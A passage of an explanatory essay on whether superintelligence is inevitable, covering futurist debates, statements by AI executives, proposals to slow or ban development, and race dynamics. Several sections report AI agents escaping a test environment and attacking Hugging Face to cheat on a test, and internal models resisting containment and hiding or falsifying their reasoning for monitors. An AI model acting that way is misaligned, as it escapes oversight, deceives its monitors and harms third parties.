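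Wood doesn't simply add the risks together, because he says disaster would come from adverse developments in two or more factors at once. If there were ten independent factors, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of two or more going wrong would be about 26%.

| What a catastrophe requires | Probability |
|---|---|
| All ten go wrong | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least two go wrong | 26% |
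| Simple addition of all ten | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the two men could agree about every factor and still reach very different conclusions. The two disagree about how many things have to fail together.

They disagreed about regulation for a related reason. More objected to rules that block an innovation until someone proves it safe, because people learn by trial and error. Wood agreed where mistakes cause only local harm, but he thought mistakes that could ruin the whole world need different rules, since nobody would be left to learn from them.

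More has since put even greater weight on what people lose by waiting. He debated Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More online in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he stressed that not using AGI is dangerous because everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AGI could help prevent. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards.

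More's argument contains some of the hope he warned about in 2002, though he wants people to work for what they hope for and doesn't promise that it will come. The argument is also in tension with what he told Prisco four months later. If language models won't lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon, pausing work on them would lead to fewer deaths than his argument suggests.

### Danaylov's story and the prison

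Danaylov, who has run Singularity Weblog for years, also objects to inevitability, mainly on moral and political grounds. Two books changed his life in 2006, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Stross's novel *Accelerando*. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) writes that "the story, not the graphs" persuaded him. This is the second such admission from inside the movement, after Yudkowsky's, and it supports critics who say that people don't come to believe in the singularity by weighing evidence. Danaylov is not embarrassed by it. He thinks facts are useless until people put them into a story.

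Danaylov now attacks the story that persuaded him. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which end with the universe waking up. Danaylov respects Kurzweil but calls this "creationism in scientific clothing", because Kurzweil promises a heaven of immortality and abundance and treats humanity as the chosen species. "Creationism" is slightly inaccurate, since Kurzweil doesn't believe anyone designed human beings. But he thinks history has a direction and a goal, and his charts of computer prices can't establish either.

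Danaylov likewise rejects Silicon Valley's claim that technology is unstoppable. "That is not a prediction. That is a prison," he writes. He grew up in communist Bulgaria and saw that the same technology had served fascism, then socialism in the East and democracy in the West. He concludes that the big choices are ethical and therefore political.

Danaylov's example of Bulgaria is good evidence that technology doesn't settle how people will live, but poor evidence that they can refuse the technology. Both sides of the Iron Curtain built nuclear weapons and computers, which is roughly what we would expect from Vinge's argument about competition. Someone could accept everything Danaylov says about Bulgaria and still believe that superintelligence is coming whatever people choose, and that only its politics are undecided.

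He also overstates his case when he says that the future is a story and not a prediction. An engineer who tells an inspiring story about a bridge still has to make it strong enough. But stories can change the outcome when people's choices depend on what they expect from one another. In the earlier example of two governments, whether they raced depended on what each expected of the other. A widely repeated claim that nobody can stop the race makes each government expect the other to build, which makes a race more likely. Telling a different story is therefore a practical way to help prevent one.

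### More's brakes in the economy and in the laboratory

More's brakes are easier to test than Danaylov's story because they should make the economy respond slowly even to very capable machines. This fits his reader's figures, which show that productivity grew more slowly from 2005 to 2020 than in the previous fifteen years, although computers kept improving. More, if he wrote the reply, had not yet seen any sign that AI was changing the trend.

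This doesn't prove that companies' habits are the cause, because growth would also be slow if the machines were less useful than their makers say. And growth could still speed up later. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with a motor, but gained much more once they rearranged their factories around electric power.

Most of More's obstacles to adoption are weak inside an AI company, where AI systems already do a growing share of the research. The researchers build the tools they use, so they don't have to trust a salesman or wait for training. They already work on computers, can often check a result by running it, and can try a new agent and drop it the next day without a customer's approval. A hospital has to deal with patients, insurers, regulators and old record systems before it can do the same. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak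 evidence of how fast research inside AI companies is moving.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies in the laboratory too, where the tasks AI can't do limit how much it speeds up research. If AI agents did their tasks instantly, a researcher who handed them a quarter of her work would get 1.3 times as much done, and one who handed over half would get twice as much done. Those gains are useful but far from an explosion. At 95%, she would get twenty times as much done, so automating the last few tasks raises output more than automating all the earlier ones.

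A slow economy could slow the laboratories mainly by reducing their funding. Investors pay for chips and researchers because they expect large profits, and those profits have to come from customers. If most customers see no effect on their own profits, investors may eventually stop paying. But investors have been willing to spend years before seeing returns, so the funding may fall late or not at all.

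### What this means for a Surge

More's two objections from 1998 now have to be judged separately. The productivity figures are consistent with his view that the world changes slowly. They don't show whether human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, because that depends on research. A superintelligence could exist in a company's data centre while national productivity was still growing at 2% a year.

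Even in the wider economy, delay alone doesn't produce a Surge. Suppose the ability of laboratories' machines doubles every year, and companies always use what laboratories had five years earlier. The companies' machines are then one thirty-second as capable as the best, but their ability also doubles every year. A constant delay moves the curve to a later date without flattening it. Flattening it requires obstacles that grow as the machines improve, or steps that no machine can shorten, such as waiting to see whether a drug harms people after ten years.

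Similar steps decide whether growth inside the laboratories can become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay from Forethought, discusses the "generation time", which is the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI to its improved successor. Growth can become infinite at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, even infinitely many rounds fit into twenty-four months. If every round takes at least a month, because training a new system takes that long, growth cannot become infinite at any date.

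The essay also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential was of this kind, and he had told More that it was compatible with a Surge. Finite growth can still be very fast. If each round of improvement takes a month and doubles a machine's ability, the machine becomes 4,096 times as capable in a year. More would be right that this isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, but most people would hardly notice the difference.

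More thinks slow institutions help make the future manageable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, treats them as part of the danger. Its thought experiment is a decade with as many discoveries and inventions as the century from 1925 to 2025, which included quantum theory and the structure of DNA. Courts and parliaments that took years to respond to each invention would have to respond to ten times as many in the same period. Their slowness would delay the uses that need their permission, but it would also delay the rules for everything else.

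More's brakes work without anyone deciding to apply them, but if they don't slow the laboratories, someone would have to do it on purpose. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published a grim forecast about AI in 2025, proposed this in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until 2040 by slowing down research, to give the world time to prepare. They still think it will come, but they treat the date as a choice.

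## Claims of inevitability in the AI industry and in politics, 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project wants governments to choose when superintelligence arrives. By the time it published its plan, the heads of the largest AI companies were saying that the singularity had already begun, and some were also asking for help to slow it down. Their claims matter more than those of earlier futurists because these executives direct the spending and can influence the laws.

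### Sam Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As evidence he cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive. He added that researchers could use AI to do AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because the systems were not yet rewriting their own code unaided. He thought systems that could work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and AI confirmed his prediction that year by proving famous open problems.

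In physics, an event horizon is the edge of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. Altman never used the word "inevitable", but his metaphor suggests it. He can't have meant a prediction horizon, because he went on to forecast the 2030s, when people would still love their families and swim in lakes. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* said he had revealed how human-level AI "is now inevitable".

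In other ways the essay is closer to More than to Vinge, because the singularity it describes is what More called a Surge. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people would soon take each wonder for granted.

Altman promised that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both of them "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Carrico had complained that futurists who promise abundance leave out the politics, and Altman's promise mentions it only in parentheses. But Altman did not promise an end to death or describe a group who would be saved, and he wanted everyone to have cheap access to superintelligence.

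In Altman's account, people had to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term. Then they had to keep any person, company or country from gaining too much control over superintelligence. Society would also have to set "broad bounds" on its use, and he wanted that conversation to start soon. These choices all concern how superintelligence turns out, rather than whether to build it.

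He gave readers little to do, though he did not tell them to wait. He wrote that the industry was "building a brain for the world", and that everyone else would adapt, have good ideas and join the conversation. Their role is similar to that of Hughes's amillennialists, who think the better world has already begun and support the institution bringing it about.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman was confident mainly because people had adapted to earlier technologies, such as those of the industrial revolution. But steam engines had no goals, so that experience is little evidence about whether anyone can solve the alignment problem, on which the rest of his plan depends.

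A year later Altman went further, saying on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, replied that the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Altman's claim is hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, he describes the transformation as gradual, so each new ability could count as another sign that it has arrived.

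Within days, Altman also told reporters at the US Capitol about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He evidently thought people could still slow a singularity that had started.

### Dario Amodei in January and in September

Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, changed his position more sharply. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, described a rite of passage for humanity that was "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, and arguably since people learned to control fire. He argued that the formula for building it was so simple that if one company did not, others would do so nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to stop them. He concluded that even slowing the technology substantially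 was "fundamentally untenable". The most he thought possible was to deny those countries advanced chips for a few years, giving democracies a lead they could use to build more carefully.

Even if the method for building advanced AI is simple, few organizations can use it to train the best models, because doing so takes billions of dollars and chips that only a few firms can make. Amodei's own plan relied on withholding those chips because so few firms can make them. The transistor was invented only once, so nobody can know how often its invention would lead to AI.

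In the same essay, Amodei criticised people who think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" and called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not ask whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the whole internet.

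Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI progress, which he stressed did not mean halting it. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify them.

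He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to make later models safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's estimate of the danger was the main thing that changed between January and September. The formula for building AI was no more complicated, and there were still rival countries. His earlier judgment of "untenable" was a prediction about what people would agree to, and he made it before he was frightened enough to ask for their agreement. He has only partly reversed his position, since he still expects progress to seem fast. But the change supports the view that how far people can slow AI depends on how dangerous they think it is.

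Amodei promises as much as Altman does. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still asks for a slower pace, so his hope of rescue has not made him passive. But he directs his requests mostly to companies and governments, and an ordinary reader who agrees with him can do little except press politicians to act.

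### "If we stop, a rival will build it"

Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban. In its current form, the argument usually names the rival and adds a recommendation:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage.
2. China will build it whether or not the United States does.
3. Nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise to stop.
4. The United States should therefore build it first.

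Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted this view. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had made the same point in an essay against AI safety regulation. Safety-minded companies use a version of it too. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules, and that their main task was not to squander their lead.

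Step 1 is the least examined. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks assume that the first country to reach human-level AI wins the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of. A slightly better model does not make up for weak factories, too little electricity or a shortage of engineers. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matters, Bauschard asks, why assume that the country that built it will still control it? The race argument holds only if AI can be powerful enough to defeat a rival state while remaining under its owner's control.

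Step 2 depends on how the rival makes progress. The newsletter essay *America First* holds that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. If China is six months behind and keeps up its own pace while American companies slow to half speed, China catches up in a year. But if Chinese companies advance largely by learning from American models, they slow down too, and may never catch up. American policy should be very different in the two cases, and evidence about where Chinese progress comes from could help settle which is closer to the truth.

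Competition between companies is a different problem from competition between countries, though people often confuse the two. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, and that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, which the two governments in the earlier example faced when there was no danger. A government can end such a dilemma among its own companies by passing a law that binds them all. No government has authority over both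 the United States and China, so they have to rely on inspection and on their interest in keeping the deal.

Money is another obstacle to halting AI development. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so millions of people who have never thought about superintelligence would lose savings if investors expected a long halt.

### Delay until 2040, or a prohibition

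The AI Futures Project responds to step 3 by proposing to make research visible. Its plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their work. Under the plan, the last stage of development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

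Kokotajlo is not against abundance, and told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Under the plan, even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan a wish list, not another prediction, and Kokotajlo admits that the people he is advising will probably not listen.

Axios summarised the group as saying that people can't stave off superintelligence, which fits awkwardly with the plan. If two rival powers can hold it back until 2040, they have solved the problems of trust and inspection that were supposed to make it unstoppable. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040 because they had kept building towards it and decided to finish. Someone could still argue that no deal lasts for ever, but that would only be a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, not by a particular date.

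Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can decline to build superhuman general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls it "far from inevitable". He distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers a system with one or two of them manageable, such as a program that is excellent at folding proteins but does nothing else. He sees the danger in combining all three at or above the level of the best people. He would prohibit that combination and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which he thinks could deliver most of what people want from medicine and science.

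Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Governments would require companies to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- They would set hard caps on it, enforced by law and by security features built into the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, and developers of safer systems would have some protection.
- Rules would become stricter as systems became more capable, and the most dangerous would need proof of safety before anyone built them.

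He thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But the caps would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of about a thousand times as much computation as it did at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would mean taking away computation that companies were already using.

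Aguirre also uses the language of inevitability, but conditionally. He writes that if the race continues much longer, it will have "an inevitable winner", AI itself. He wants readers to conclude that they should stop the race, and he says that what is missing is political and social will. He thinks humanity might still choose to build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do it safely, so his position is closer to Kokotajlo's than their slogans suggest.

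On 22 October 2025 Aguirre's institute launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed within weeks.

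Several religious leaders also signed, including the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Moore and Kim were asking governments to act, although belief in the Rapture is most common among evangelicals. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary".

In a poll of Americans that the institute published with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone may dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion about it, and still want America to win. The 64% is better evidence that most Americans oppose a race.

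Signatures alone may achieve little. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored the same institute's March 2023 request for a six-month pause.

### Laboratories and governments in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the strongest doubts came from inside the companies. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on frontier models after the attack on Hugging Face.

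In November Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model. Rivals can't agree on a limit unless they can measure it, and they already know how to calculate perplexity. But developers now make much of their progress by rewarding models for completing tasks, which might make a model far more capable while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary text.

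For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a journalist may not be typical of the staff.

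OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". These delays count against the strongest form of the race argument, that no company can wait at all. But they were short, and both companies were far ahead of most competitors.

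A company that withholds a model from the public has still built it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the best models stay inside the laboratories and help design their successors, an intelligence explosion could begin without a product launch, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

Governments mostly talked about controlling AI. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke there and offered Britain's help as an "honest broker" to draw up one set of global standards.

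On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

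None of the four guardrails mentions a ban, but the first forbids building a superintelligence unless someone can show that people would be able to step in and correct it. The compact's effect would therefore depend on who has to prove what, which Burnham has not specified.

The United States and China came closer to each other on AI than Trump's speech suggested. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to the Chinese account, reported by the journalist Catherine Thorbecke in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary claimed that the leaders had also agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks includes this. The Institute for Progress, an American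 think tank, wants the two governments to use their existing official dialogue on AI to write guidelines on rapid gains in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Without such preparation, neither side could safely accept a limit even if both wanted one.

### Human cloning and biological weapons

People who call superintelligence inevitable sometimes argue that humanity always builds whatever it can. Aguirre responds by listing things that governments have restricted, including weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans.

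Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many people expected a cloned human baby within a few years. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and the United Nations called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban. In 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that awaits the return of extraterrestrials, announced a cloned baby but never produced proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that the technical obstacles are not absolute, but by 2026 nobody had publicly shown a cloned child.

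The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1972 countries began to sign a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The treaty still has no inspectors. Yet most countries have kept to it, and no army has used these weapons in a major war since.

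| Condition | Reproductive cloning | Biological weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for breaking the rule | Small, since most infertile couples have other treatments | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Possibly enormous |
| Acceptable substitute | Cloning animals and human cells | Other weapons | Tool AI, if it is good enough |
| Can others detect a breach? | Yes, once someone presents the child | With difficulty, since the work looks like vaccine research | Large collections of chips are easy to find, but better software is not |
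| Clear line | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb | Blurred by research on defences | No agreed line |
| Damage from one breach | Terrible for one family | Many deaths, but other countries can respond | Perhaps irreversible |

These cases refute the general rule. They also weaken the claim that nobody will ever stop first, because Nixon did. But he gave up weapons his generals did not much value, and nuclear weapons already protected the country. Neither anthrax nor human cloning offered the prospect of trillion-dollar profits.

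Superintelligence is easier to police than either, as long as developing it takes so many chips. But the rewards are far larger, and a treaty on superintelligence might not survive one large violation, as a treaty on biological weapons can.

### How a belief in inevitability can help to make itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is failing. They all rush to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. The rumour was false at first, but the withdrawals made it true. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

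A race can start in the same way. In the earlier example of two governments, each puts the chance of disaster at 50%, and each should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in three. Suppose both put that chance at 40% at first, so neither builds. Then executives and commentators spend a year saying that nobody can stop superintelligence, and each government's estimate falls to 30%. Now both build, although the machines, the danger and what each government wants are all unchanged. Each can then point to the other's programme as proof that the race was inevitable.

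The belief can also change where people put their money and effort. Investors who think superintelligence is certain pay for the chips that make it more likely. Politicians who think a treaty is hopeless don't spend years negotiating one, so inspectors never get the tools they would need. The lack of tools then becomes another reason to think a treaty is hopeless.

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project. Scientists had urged the United States to start that project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued because the people involved by then had other reasons to finish it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because of the finding.

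Talk of inevitability may also have the opposite effect, since people who hear that a dangerous machine is certain to arrive soon may demand that someone prevent it. In the same week that Altman said the singularity was here, more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked for a way to slow it down. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains their alarm better than anything he said, but the timing shows that excitement about the singularity and pressure for limits can grow together.

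Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger. Experiments on belief in moral progress found almost no link between thinking it inevitable and giving less to charity, but this may not apply to an AI race, because donors don't have to guess what a rival will do. A better experiment would tell some officials that a rival country is certain to build superintelligence and others that it is undecided, then ask both groups how they would respond to an offer of mutual limits. Records of government decisions would be stronger evidence. The belief helped to cause the race if the records show that Chinese planners sped up because American executives had declared it unstoppable, and that American planners then sped up in response, but not if both had already settled on their programmes for profit or prestige.

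The AI companies may provide a test sooner. Their employees say the companies can't slow down because their competitors won't. An agreement between the United States and China on limits that inspectors can check would remove that reason. Companies that were sincere about it should support the agreement, and any that lobby against it will have shown that they had other reasons to race.
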